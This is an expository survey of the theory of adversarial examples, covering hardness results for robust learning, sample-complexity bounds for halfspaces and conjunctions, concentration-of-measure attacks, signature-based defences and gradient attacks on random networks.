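A designer can make the task easy for a key holder by building sparse parity checks into the code. Each check sums a small odd number of bits, and the result is even for members of the code and odd for their flipped versions. For strings of 80,000 bits, the construction gives 10,000 checks on 31 bits each, and with high probability no bit appears in more than 31 checks. An attacker who changes 100 bits can then affect at most 3,100 checks, so a majority vote of the checks still gives the right label. Finding these checks from examples is as hard as learning parity with noise. If the attacker can change a constant fraction of the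 bits, a stronger version of the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard implies that no efficient robust classifier exists for random codes, though one with unlimited computing power still does.

### The statistical query version

The result without a cryptographic assumption uses the *statistical query model*, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner receives averages over the data instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of at most τ. For instance, it could estimate how often an image has the label "cat" and a bright pixel in one corner. A learner with real data can answer T such queries from about T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries with an error of 0.01 require about ten million examples.

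Many learning methods fit this model, including logistic regression and support vector machines. Gradient descent also fits it, because a gradient is an average over the data.

The hard task in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* hides the label from such averages. To see how, compare two distributions on a line:

- A takes the values −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2.
- B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each.

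A and B both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. Yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B, so a single sample is enough to tell which distribution it came from. Distributions with more values can match more moments and still be separate, and adding a little noise makes them smooth.

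The task uses k secret perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, the input follows A for label 0 and B for label 1. Along all other directions, it is Gaussian. With 100 secret directions and no added noise, inputs with different labels are at least 7.3 apart, so somebody who knows the directions can build a classifier that tolerates any perturbation of size up to about 3.6.

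Both classes look almost exactly Gaussian to a learner who doesn't know the secret directions. If only three moments matched, a learner could find the directions from fourth-power averages, so the actual construction matches a number of moments that grows with d. A query then gives useful information only if it happens to align with the secret directions. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices of directions, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

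This task is hard to learn even without an attacker. Bubeck and his co-authors make it easy to learn in that setting by adding a coordinate that is 0 for one label and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can predict the label from this coordinate, but an attacker who can move the input by more than ρ can erase the difference between the two values.

The robust classifier in this version tolerates perturbations of size about (log d)^0.49, whereas a typical input has length √d. When d, the number of dimensions, is one million, these are about 3.6 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The cryptographic version tolerates much larger perturbations, proportional to √d, which is the largest possible order of magnitude.

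The theorem also doesn't cover learners that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour methods. Such learners can be efficient on tasks where statistical queries are not, such as learning linear codes, which can be done by solving linear equations. Bubeck and his co-authors believe their task is hard for every efficient algorithm, but they could not prove it.

### From failed learning to cryptography

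Cryptography gives tasks where a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find one. Degwekar and colleagues proved a partial converse. If some classifier is robust on at least 90% of inputs with each label, but a single efficient attacker reduces every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy, then one-way functions exist.

The proof applies the attacker to random inputs with each label, which gives two distributions of perturbed inputs. The robust classifier outputs 1 on at least 90% of inputs from one distribution and at most 10% from the other, so the two are very different. But no efficient algorithm can reliably tell them apart, because it could serve as an efficient robust classifier. By a standard theorem, any such pair yields a one-way function if both distributions can be sampled efficiently.

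Some of these tasks would give a weak form of public-key encryption. To send a secret bit, the sender generates an input with that label and runs the attacker on it. The recipient decrypts the result with the robust classifier. This works only if anyone can generate fresh inputs and the recipient can create the task together with its robust classifier, which may be impossible for a task found in nature.

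Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification could be used to build cryptography. They therefore suggest an optimistic reading, in which robust classifiers for natural tasks can be found efficiently whenever they exist, and researchers have not discovered the right algorithm.

The theorem gives this reading only limited support. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so deriving them from photographs would be consistent with what they believe. The theorem also requires one attacker that defeats every learned classifier without examining it, whereas real attackers usually adapt their perturbations to a particular model. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether failure against adaptive attackers would also imply one-way functions. For any time limit, they can combine adaptive attackers into one that defeats every classifier that runs within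 the limit. However, this combined attacker needs more time than the classifiers do, so the construction is not enough to obtain one-way functions.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every efficiently learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all much weaker attackers or a single attack that fools all much weaker defenders. "Much weaker" means having less than about the square root of the other side's computing power. The attacks need not be small perturbations, but defenders must be unable to tell them from ordinary inputs.

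### Whether computation explains adversarial examples

Bubeck and his co-authors listed several possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable. Each of them is true of some constructed task.

| Possible reason | A task where it holds | Main objection for images |
|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Two classes that each cover half of a high-dimensional sphere | People seem to be robust |
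| One exists, but none is efficient | Generator output and random strings, with no trapdoor | People also classify quickly |
| Learning one takes too many examples | Two well-separated Gaussian clouds | General bounds on the number of examples are modest |
| Finding one takes too much computation | The same strings with a trapdoor | Nobody has found a natural task of this kind |
| Nobody has found the right algorithm yet | Two concentric spheres | Years of attempts have had limited success |

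The sphere in the first row shows that high dimension alone can cause vulnerability. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, all but about three in ten million points are within 0.05 of any region that covers half the sphere. So however the sphere is divided into two equal classes, an attacker can move almost any point into the other class by shifting it at most 0.05. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses related geometric inequalities to show that image-processing networks with random weights have adversarial examples, so training isn't always the cause. But real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and the classes may be much further apart there.

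*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. A shortage of examples therefore also seems unlikely to be the general explanation.

People recognise slightly altered images with few errors, although some perturbations fool them too. This suggests that efficient robust classifiers for images exist, but training may still be unable to find one. The tasks with a secret key also have efficient robust classifiers, which are hard to find without the key. However, evolution and childhood learning had limited computing power too, so if human vision is robust, some feasible process must have produced it, though perhaps with much more computation than today's training uses or with better data than labelled photographs.

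Image classifiers also do better than the learners in these constructions. In 2018 the best defence for CIFAR-10 was just under 50% accurate under small perturbations, when ordinary accuracy was above 95%. That is far from robust, but random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Image classification therefore can't be hard in the strong sense of these theorems, in which every efficient learner can only guess. Computational limits could still explain part of the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy if some robust features of images are easy to learn and others are not.

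Evidence from adversarial training is ambiguous. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that this training often gives a low robust error on the training data and a high one on new data. Success in fitting the perturbed training examples does not rule out a computational explanation, because a learner in the pseudorandom-function task would show the same pattern if it decoded and memorised every training string. It would have no robust error on the training data but would do no better than chance on new inputs.

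The concentric spheres task is the clearest case of vulnerability caused by the design and training of the networks rather than the difficulty of the task. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell points on a sphere from points on a larger one around it, and found adversarial examples near most points. Yet a simple classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with a threshold is robust. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, a threshold of 1.15 tolerates any perturbation smaller than 0.15.

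Other explanations concern the features that networks learn. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain patterns which predict the label well but which small perturbations can reverse, and that ordinary training uses these patterns because they improve accuracy. The extra coordinate in the constructed tasks is an extreme example. This explanation is compatible with the computational one, since fragile patterns can explain why ordinary training produces fragile classifiers, and computational limits can explain why robust ones are hard to find. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

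The most important open question for the computational explanation is whether robust learning is hard for natural data. The question is difficult to state precisely because researchers don't agree on the distribution of natural images. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, answer a simpler version for Gaussian data. They consider all classifiers for which, at every distance r, a random point lies within r of the decision boundary with probability at most Kr. A small K means that few points are easy to attack.

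Earlier algorithms could learn classifiers almost as accurate as the best one of this type, but those classifiers might not be robust. The algorithms fit a polynomial to the labels and classify each point by the polynomial's sign, which can change too often. One could require the polynomial to vary little around most points, but finding its largest value within a given distance of a point is NP-hard.

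Lange and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the polynomial Q an extra input a for distance. They require Q to grow at least as fast with a as it does with any movement of x. Moving x by a distance r can then raise Q(x, 0) no higher than Q(x, r) and lower it no lower than Q(x, −r). The difference between these two values bounds the variation around x without any search. The algorithm enforces the requirement only approximately and smooths the polynomial afterwards.

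The resulting classifier has an error within ε of the best possible, and the probability that a random point is within distance r of its boundary is at most a constant times Kr. If Kr is at most about ε, the running time on Gaussian data is roughly d to the power K²/ε², which is about what the best known algorithms need without robustness. That is still very slow, since the exponent is about 100 for K = 1 and ε = 0.1. The result doesn't contradict the hardness of the other tasks, because their data are either bit strings or resemble a Gaussian only in their lower moments.

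## Learning halfspaces and conjunctions robustly

The tasks with secret keys are artificial, so theorists have also studied how many examples and how much computing time robust learning requires for some of the simplest classes of classifiers. These include halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, and conjunctions, which output yes when every variable on some list is true.

### How many examples

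The VC dimension of a class, d, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can label any three points that are not on a line in every way, but no set of four. For example, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. In general, the VC dimension of halfspaces is one more than the number of coordinates. Ordinary learning to within an error of ε takes about d/ε examples if some classifier in the class is perfect, and about d/ε² if none is.

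A learner is *proper* if it must output a member of the class and *improper* if it may output anything. Montasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. Their construction starts from 3m points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class labels almost every input positive, but for m of the 3m points, it labels a single input in the perturbation set negative. No two classifiers share a negative input.

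Suppose the target is a classifier picked at random, and the data are drawn from the 2m points where it has no weak spot, all labelled yes. A proper learner that sees m examples can choose a classifier with no weak spots near them. But that classifier's m weak spots must then lie near the other points, and on average at least half of them are near points the data are drawn from. The learner's robust error is therefore at least 1/4 on average. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it sees.

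An improper learner can take a majority vote of three different classifiers from the class. At most one of the three labels any given point negative, so the majority labels every point positive and no perturbation can change its prediction.

The improper learner of 2019 also used votes, but its bound on the number of examples grew with d times d\*, where d\* is the *dual* VC dimension, the VC dimension after points and classifiers swap roles. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10. In August 2026 Omar Montasser removed the factor d\* in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. The method draws random resamples of the training data, finds a classifier in the class with the lowest possible robust error on each resample, and takes a majority vote of these classifiers. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, n examples give a robust error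 of order d/n, the same as in ordinary learning.

In September Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri independently proved the same bound in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They also matched ordinary learning up to a constant factor when no classifier in the class is perfect. They vote over all subsets of the training data. For the case with a perfect classifier, they leave out one of the m examples, train the vote on the rest and let an attacker perturb the one left out. They show that the attacker succeeds for at most 60d of the m examples, so the average robust error on new data is at most 60d/m. The argument for d = 1 is short enough to give here.

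1. Suppose the attacker succeeds for q examples, and let zᵢ be the perturbed version of example i that fools the vote. At least half of the subsets without example i must then give a classifier that errs at zᵢ. These are at least a quarter of all subsets.
2. On average, a subset's classifier therefore errs at no fewer than q/4 of these q points. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets give a classifier that errs at q/5 or more of them.
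3. A class of VC dimension 1 can produce at most q + 1 patterns of right and wrong answers on q points. So at least a fraction 1/(16(q + 1)) of all subsets give the same pattern, with the same q/5 or more errors.
4. A robust fit never errs in the perturbation set of an example it was fitted to. All these subsets must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.

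Together, steps 3 and 4 give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(q + 1), which is false for every q above 48.

Both papers are very recent, but they reach the main result in different ways, and this argument is easy to check. Robustness requires extra computation. Montasser proves that for some classes a learner needs at least d\* robust fits, even with unlimited data, whereas three ordinary fits are enough for ordinary learning.

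The bounds compare worst cases, so robust learning can still require more data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 example with two Gaussian clouds in k dimensions, where ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples and robust learning takes at least about √k/log k. This is consistent with the new theorems, under which the number of examples can grow in proportion to k.

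### Halfspaces with clean and noisy labels

Both voting methods assume an algorithm that computes a robust fit. For halfspaces this is easy if the labels are clean, meaning that some halfspace classifies every training example robustly. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to γ, the learner can find such a halfspace by solving a linear program that requires every training example to have a margin larger than γ times the sum of the absolute weights. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, proved that halfspaces are robustly learnable in polynomial time in this setting, with no loss in the radius.

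When labels are wrong in an arbitrary pattern, the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best halfspace. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) points out that this is intractable even without an attacker, and even if the learner only has to do slightly better than chance.

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) relaxes the goal in two ways. The learner's robust error is compared with the lowest that any halfspace achieves at radius γ, but is measured at a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.9γ. It may also be somewhat larger than that lowest error, for example 1.1 times as large. Inputs are scaled to have length at most 1 for Euclidean distance, or coordinates between −1 and 1 for the max-norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate.

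The algorithm uses an older learner that receives examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake. If the examples are consistent with some halfspace that is robust at radius γ, this learner makes at most M mistakes. When labels are noisy, some examples would mislead the learner, so the algorithm guesses which examples to use.

1. Ask the learner for a halfspace.
2. If the halfspace classifies every example robustly, stop. Otherwise, stop with probability 1/2.
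3. If not stopping, pick one of the misclassified examples at random, give it to the learner and repeat.

As long as the current halfspace has more than 1.1 times the error of the best one, the best halfspace correctly classifies at least one in eleven of the examples the current one gets wrong. Each pick therefore has a reasonable chance of being useful, and M useful picks are enough. A run succeeds with probability at least about (1/40)^(M+1), so the algorithm runs many times and keeps the best result. Even with M = 10, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ runs.

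For Euclidean distance, M is proportional to 1/γ² and does not depend on the number of coordinates n, so the running time is 2^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial. For the max-norm, M is proportional to (log n)/γ², so the exponential factor becomes n^O(1/γ²). With γ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 10³⁰⁰, ignoring the constants in the exponents.

No proper learner can do much better. For Euclidean distance, this follows from *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019). For the max-norm, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to 1/γ², assuming that it takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

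The proof traces the difficulty to a puzzle in which k players each choose one of n options, and the choices are supposed to agree within small groups. Trying every combination takes about nᵏ steps, and under the assumption no method is much faster. The reduction assigns a coordinate to each player-option pair, and the intended halfspace puts weight 1/k on each player's choice. Each training example gives the weights random signs, with the same sign for choices that agree.

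With 100 players in groups of four, if every group agrees, the score is a sum of 25 terms of size 0.04 with random signs, so its typical size is 0.04 × √25 = 0.2. If no players agree, the score is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01, which cancel more, and its typical size is 0.1. A halfspace with a margin near 0.2 therefore reveals a solution to the puzzle. In general, the margin γ is about 1/√k, so k is about 1/γ² and the search covers about n^(1/γ²) combinations.

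Earlier reductions checked only a few players per example, which limited the margin to about 1/k, so they could not have shown that the exponent grows as fast as 1/γ².

### Quadratic boundaries

Robust learning can be hard even without label noise if the boundary is curved. A *polynomial threshold function* outputs yes when some polynomial of the inputs is positive, so a halfspace is the degree-1 case. With degree 2 and clean labels, ordinary learning is still easy, because the learner can treat every product such as x₁x₂ as a new coordinate and use linear programming. Robust learning is much harder because the learner has to consider how an attacker can change all the products together.

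Dividing a graph's nodes into two parts gives an example. Each node i has a variable xᵢ between −1 and 1, and each edge between nodes i and j adds (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to a sum. When every variable is −1 or 1, the sum counts the edges between the two parts. The sum is linear in each variable separately, so it reaches its maximum over the box of allowed values at a corner. A classifier raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold t. For a triangle, the sum is 1.5 at the centre of the box and at most 2 anywhere in it, so the classifier with t = 2.5 is robust on the box. For a general graph, deciding whether the classifier is robust means deciding whether some division cuts more than t edges, which is NP-hard.

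This alone does not make learning hard, because a learner given only one data point can output a constant classifier, which is trivially robust. Awasthi and colleagues therefore construct about n² labelled points for which any robust degree-2 classifier must be close to a given polynomial. Whether a robust classifier exists then reveals the polynomial's maximum. They conclude that robust learning with degree-2 classifiers is intractable unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

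They also give an efficient learner that loses only a factor of order √(log n) in the radius. It looks for a polynomial that fits the training data, runs an attack on each example, and adds any successful attack as a new constraint. The attack solves a semidefinite relaxation and then draws a random perturbation that matches the solution on average. Each coordinate is roughly Gaussian, and the largest of the n coordinates exceeds the typical one by a factor of about √(2 ln n), or 3.7 for n = 1,000, so the attack may need a larger box than the attacker is allowed. A substantially smaller loss would require progress on a well-studied approximation problem, and some loss that grows with n is unavoidable under standard assumptions.

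### Two meanings of the correct label

So far, the correct label of a perturbed input has been the label of the original. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) compares this definition with another. Let c be the true rule, h the learned classifier, x the original input and z a perturbed version. The attacker wins under the usual definition if h(z) ≠ c(x), and under the alternative if h(z) ≠ c(z). The alternative therefore requires the classifier to match the true rule on every perturbed input the attacker can choose.

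The two agree if the true label never changes within a perturbation set, but can differ greatly if it does. The table gives the robust error when inputs are random bits and the attacker may flip a limited number of them. Parity is the function that outputs yes if the number of ones is odd.

| True rule and attacker | Classifier | Error, original's label | Error, new point's label |
|---|---|---|---|
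| Parity, one flip | The true rule | 100% | 0% |
| Parity, one flip | Always "no" | 50% | 100% |
| Conjunction of 40 variables, 20 flips | The true rule | 56% | 0% |
| Conjunction of 40 variables, 20 flips | Always "no" | About 1 in 10¹² | 56% |

Under the usual definition, a constant classifier beats the true rule in both cases. The true rule is always perfect under the alternative definition, but a learner may be unable to find it.

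Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the alternative definition, no learner can robustly learn conjunctions of unnegated variables from polynomially many uniformly random inputs if the attacker may flip more than logarithmically many bits. For example, if two conjunctions each contain 40 of 1,000 variables and share none, a random input satisfies each with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The chance that any of a million random inputs satisfies either conjunction is about two in a million. The learner therefore almost certainly sees only the answer "no", whichever of the two is the true rule.

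The attacker can reach inputs where the two conjunctions disagree. With probability 56%, a random input has at least 20 of the second conjunction's variables switched on, and the attacker can switch on the rest with at most 20 flips. The new input satisfies the second conjunction and almost certainly not the first. Either answer the classifier gives on that input is wrong for one of the two conjunctions, so its robust error is at least 28% for at least one of them.

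The argument works only if the conjunctions are long enough that the learner's random examples almost never satisfy them, and short enough that the attacker can complete them by flipping bits. For a conjunction of L variables to go unsatisfied in a polynomial number of examples, L must grow faster than log n, and completing it takes about L/2 flips. An attacker limited to five flips could complete a conjunction of 40 variables on fewer than one input in a million, so the learner can ignore it. The same attacker can often complete conjunctions of ten variables, but one random input in 1,024 satisfies each one, so the learner sees plenty of examples that do.

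Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for attackers who can flip at most logarithmically many bits. Against these attackers, an ordinary learning algorithm is robust if it is run to a somewhat higher accuracy. The theorem covers decision lists, which are chains of rules such as "if x₃ then yes, else if x₇ then no", each testing one variable. It holds for any distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

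Without such a condition on the data, an attacker who flips a single bit defeats every learner for any nontrivial class. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, no learner can tell from any number of examples whether the label follows x₁ or x₂, and an attacker who flips either one makes the two rules disagree.

This is consistent with the theorem that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, because that theorem compares the prediction on a perturbed input with the original input's label. Neither rule is robust under that definition, since flipping the rule's variable always changes its answer. The theorem guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the best classifier in the class, so its guarantee is vacuous here.

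Conjunctions are hard to learn robustly because the learner lacks information, not computing time. A learner that can query the labels of inputs it chooses can identify a conjunction over n variables with n queries. Each query sets every variable except one to true, and the label is negative exactly when that variable is in the conjunction.

### From small classes to networks

The new bounds on the number of examples also apply to neural networks, but they are far too weak to explain how networks behave in practice. The VC dimension d of a ReLU network is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. For ten million weights and a robust error ε of 1%, d/ε is a billion examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Robust training on CIFAR-10 could therefore succeed or fail without contradicting the theory.

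The voting methods suggest an experiment in which networks trained adversarially on random subsets of the data vote on each label. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this would narrow the gap between robust error on training data and on new data. Their proof requires each classifier to be a true robust fit, but adversarial training only approximates one. The vote may also need very many networks, since the known bound on d\* for networks of threshold units is polynomial in d.

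The lower bounds on computing time transfer less well, because they cover only proper learners. A network trained on noisy data to compete with the best robust halfspace does not have to be a halfspace itself, so the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues does not apply. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* describes the improper case as a challenging open problem. The degree-2 result has the same limitation, but it shows that robust learning can become hard as soon as the attacker's best move is no longer a simple sum, even with perfect labels.

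The result on conjunctions also covers improper learners, so a network trained on the same examples would fail too. The same problem can occur with images, even though they are not random bit strings, if several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on inputs that the attacker can produce. Adversarial training cannot determine which rule is right, because it gives every perturbed image the label of the original. If the true label changes within the perturbation set, someone has to label the perturbed images for the learner.

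## Defences that rely on the attacker's limited computing power

Limits on an attacker's computing power can also help the defender. An encrypted message is safe even though a key that opens it exists, because nobody can find the key in a reasonable time. A model with adversarial examples might be safe in the same way if they are too hard to find. Worst-case NP-hardness doesn't ensure this, since finding them could still be easy for almost every network and input.

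### Almost every input is close to an error

In many spaces, including the high-dimensional sphere, every region that isn't extremely small lies close to almost every point, a property called *concentration of measure*. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) applied this property to the region where a classifier errs. In such spaces, a classifier with a non-negligible error rate has an error near almost every input.

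If each input is 10,000 random bits, the number of ones has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. A classifier that errs on inputs with at least 5,117 ones is then wrong on about 1% of inputs. Since 99% of inputs have at least 4,884 ones, an attacker can turn any of these into an error by flipping at most 233 bits. By a theorem that Lawrence Harper proved in 1966, no other set of inputs of the same size is harder to reach by flipping bits. So for any classifier that errs on about 1% of inputs, 99% of inputs are within 233 flips, or 2.3% of their bits, of an error.

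This shows only that the nearby errors exist. An attacker who flips 233 bits at random would succeed less than once in 10¹⁴ attempts. A typical input needs 117 more ones, but random flips change the number of ones by only about 15, because flips in opposite directions cancel. In this example the attacker could turn zeros into ones instead, but a real error region may have no simple description.

### Finding the error in polynomial time

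Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that a polynomial-time attacker can often find a nearby error anyway. They assume a *product distribution*, in which the n coordinates of an input are independent. The attacker can sample inputs, query the classifier and look up true labels. If the classifier's error rate is μ, the attacker can raise it to any chosen ρ below 1 by changing, on average, at most

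(2/μ) √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. For 10,000 bits, an error rate of 10% and a target of 99%, this is about 4,600 bits. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives more than 10,000 and is useless.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) closed this gap in *Computational Concentration of Measure*. If the error region has probability ε, their polynomial-time attack succeeds on all but a fraction δ of inputs and changes at most a constant times √(n ln(1/(εδ))) coordinates. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can improve this guarantee by at most a constant factor.

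The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each step, let p be the probability of ending in the error region if the attacker keeps the coordinates chosen so far and redraws all later ones at random. p starts at ε and ends at 0 or 1. For a small threshold λ, the attacker treats each coordinate as follows.

1. If some value would multiply p by at least e^λ, use the value that raises p most.
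2. Otherwise, if the present value would divide p by at least e^λ, replace it with the value that is best for p.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

An attacker who knows p exactly always succeeds, because these rules never let p reach 0. To bound the number of changes, follow ln p, which has to rise from ln ε to 0. Each change either raises ln p by at least λ or prevents a fall of at least λ. Apart from these changes, ln p drifts at random, and this drift lowers it by at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. Therefore

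λ × (average number of changes) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best choice of λ gives an average of at most √(2n ln(1/ε)) changes. For 10,000 bits and ε = 1%, λ is about 0.03 and the bound is 303 bits.

In the earlier example, setting the first bit to one multiplies p by about 1.027, which is below the threshold of 1.031, so the attacker does not change it. If the early bits happen to contain too many zeros, p drops and each extra one multiplies it by a larger factor. Once p falls to about 0.3%, the attacker starts setting bits to one.

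In the 2018 attack, the attacker reacts to absolute changes in p of about 1/√n, rather than to relative changes. When ε is that small, a few unlucky coordinates can bring p to zero before the attacker reacts.

A real attacker has to estimate p by completing the input at random many times and counting errors. With 10,000 bits and ε = 1%, an accurate enough estimate takes roughly 100,000 completions, so the whole attack takes on the order of a billion. Running a small network that many times is feasible, but counting errors also requires a true label for each completion, and getting a billion labels from people is infeasible. The attacker can avoid needing true labels by aiming for a particular answer, such as "cat", instead of an error. The target region is then the set of inputs classified as "cat".

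Most of these completions share only their first part with the original input. Etesami and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable, because an attacker who asks only about inputs within the allowed distance needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

The theorem has two limitations for images. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech. The theorem also defines an error by the true label of the new input, and changing 303 bits may produce an input that a person would label differently too.

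Independence is more realistic for training sets, since theorists usually assume that examples are independent draws. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody therefore also apply their attack to training data. Suppose that 1% of random training sets of 50,000 examples give a model that fails on a particular test input. The idealised attacker can make this failure certain by replacing an average of about 680 examples with other correctly labelled ones. But each estimate of p would take about half a million training runs, and the attacker needs an estimate for each of the 50,000 examples. The attack runs in polynomial time but takes far too much computation to be practical for any large model.

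### Inputs that carry signatures

Product distributions leave little room for a computational defence, but other distributions leave more. Garg and colleagues start from any classifier that rarely errs on ordinary inputs but often errs under attack. They change the task by attaching a digital signature to each input.

1. Draw an input x with its label, and generate a new pair of signing and verification keys.
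2. Sign x with the signing key, then discard that key.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, and attach the signature and the encoded key to x.

The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs h(x). Otherwise, it rejects the input. The attacker wins only if the classifier outputs a wrong label.

A common signature scheme has 256-bit verification keys and 512-bit signatures. Suppose that h errs on 5% of inputs, that flipping 20 bits of x raises this to 90%, that the code stretches the key to 10,000 bits and corrects any 1,250 changes, and that the attacker may flip 600 bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power can flip 20 bits of x, find a valid signature for the result by exhaustive search, and write it over the old one. This takes at most 532 flips and succeeds on 90% of inputs. A polynomial-time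 attacker can't forge the signature, and can't substitute their own key because 600 flips don't change the key that the decoder recovers. The error rate therefore stays at 5%, plus a negligible amount.

Each input needs its own key. If the whole task used a single key, the learner would have to receive the verification key as well as the examples, and only someone with the secret signing key could generate data.

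Some systems, such as a car that has to react to a traffic sign, can't reject an input. For these systems, Garg and colleagues construct a second task, where the label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Each input contains many copies of its signature, or of an invalid string, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker with limited computing power can't forge a signature to change the answer from 0 to 1, or destroy enough copies to change it from 1 to 0. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy in each input labelled 0, so the classifier always answers 1 and is wrong half the time.

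The attack on product distributions fails here because the parts of an input depend on each other. After changing x, the attacker would have to forge a signature by drawing one that matches the new x under the same key.

### Why such a gap needs hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that a polynomial-time learner produces classifiers on which efficient attackers succeed with probability at most α and unlimited attackers succeed with probability at least β, where β exceeds α by a non-negligible amount. Suppose also that sampling the data and checking distances can both be done efficiently. Then an efficient algorithm can generate formulas that are almost always satisfiable, but for which no efficient algorithm finds a satisfying assignment with more than negligible probability.

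One can generate such formulas by training a classifier h, drawing a labelled input (x, y), and translating the statement "some x′ within the allowed distance of x has h(x′) ≠ y" into a formula. A satisfying assignment describes an adversarial example. The formula is therefore satisfiable with probability at least β, but any efficient algorithm finds a satisfying assignment with probability at most α.

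Repetition widens the gap. If α = 10% and β = 60%, about 600 of 1,000 such formulas are satisfiable, and an efficient algorithm solves about 100 on average. A puzzle that requires solutions to 350 of the 1,000 almost always has a solution, but efficient algorithms often fail to solve it. Combining many of these puzzles makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

These formulas are hard on average, but they don't necessarily give a one-way function, since whoever generates them need not know their solutions.

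### One gradient step against random networks

Images have neither independent pixels nor signatures, so these results don't determine how hard it is to attack an image classifier. Theorists have also studied attacks on networks with random weights, such as a network before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider

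f(x) = (a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_k max(0, w_k·x)) / √k,

where each wᵢ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1 and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d coordinates and length √d, and the sign of f(x) is the label.

They prove that one step along the gradient of f, in the direction that moves f towards zero, changes the label with probability at least 1 − γ. The step's length is at most a constant times √(log(1/γ)), however large d is. The number of units k must be at least about d log²d and less than exponential in a small power of d.

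This is because f is almost linear near x. Both f(x) and its gradient have a typical size of about 0.7, so if f were exactly linear, a step of length about 1 would bring f to zero, and a slightly longer step would change its sign. For d = 10,000, the input has length 100, so such a step changes it by about 1%. The step changes each wᵢ·x, which has a typical size of 1, by about 0.01, so only about 0.3% of the units switch on or off. The gradient therefore hardly changes during the step.

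For ReLU networks, a step along a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k also works. This direction is the same for every input, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient at x.

This work extends a 2020 result by Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham, who showed that many steps of gradient descent find adversarial examples if the network has far fewer units than input coordinates. Their result also covers deeper networks whose layers shrink quickly. Peter Bartlett and colleagues treated more general deep networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other kinds of unit. For two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues left open the cases where the number of units is close to d or exponential in d.

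These theorems show that a complicated formula with many units doesn't by itself make attacks hard. They don't apply directly to trained networks, since adversarial training gives some protection against single gradient steps. But Bubeck and colleagues note that multi-step attacks still succeed against networks trained only on single-step attacks.
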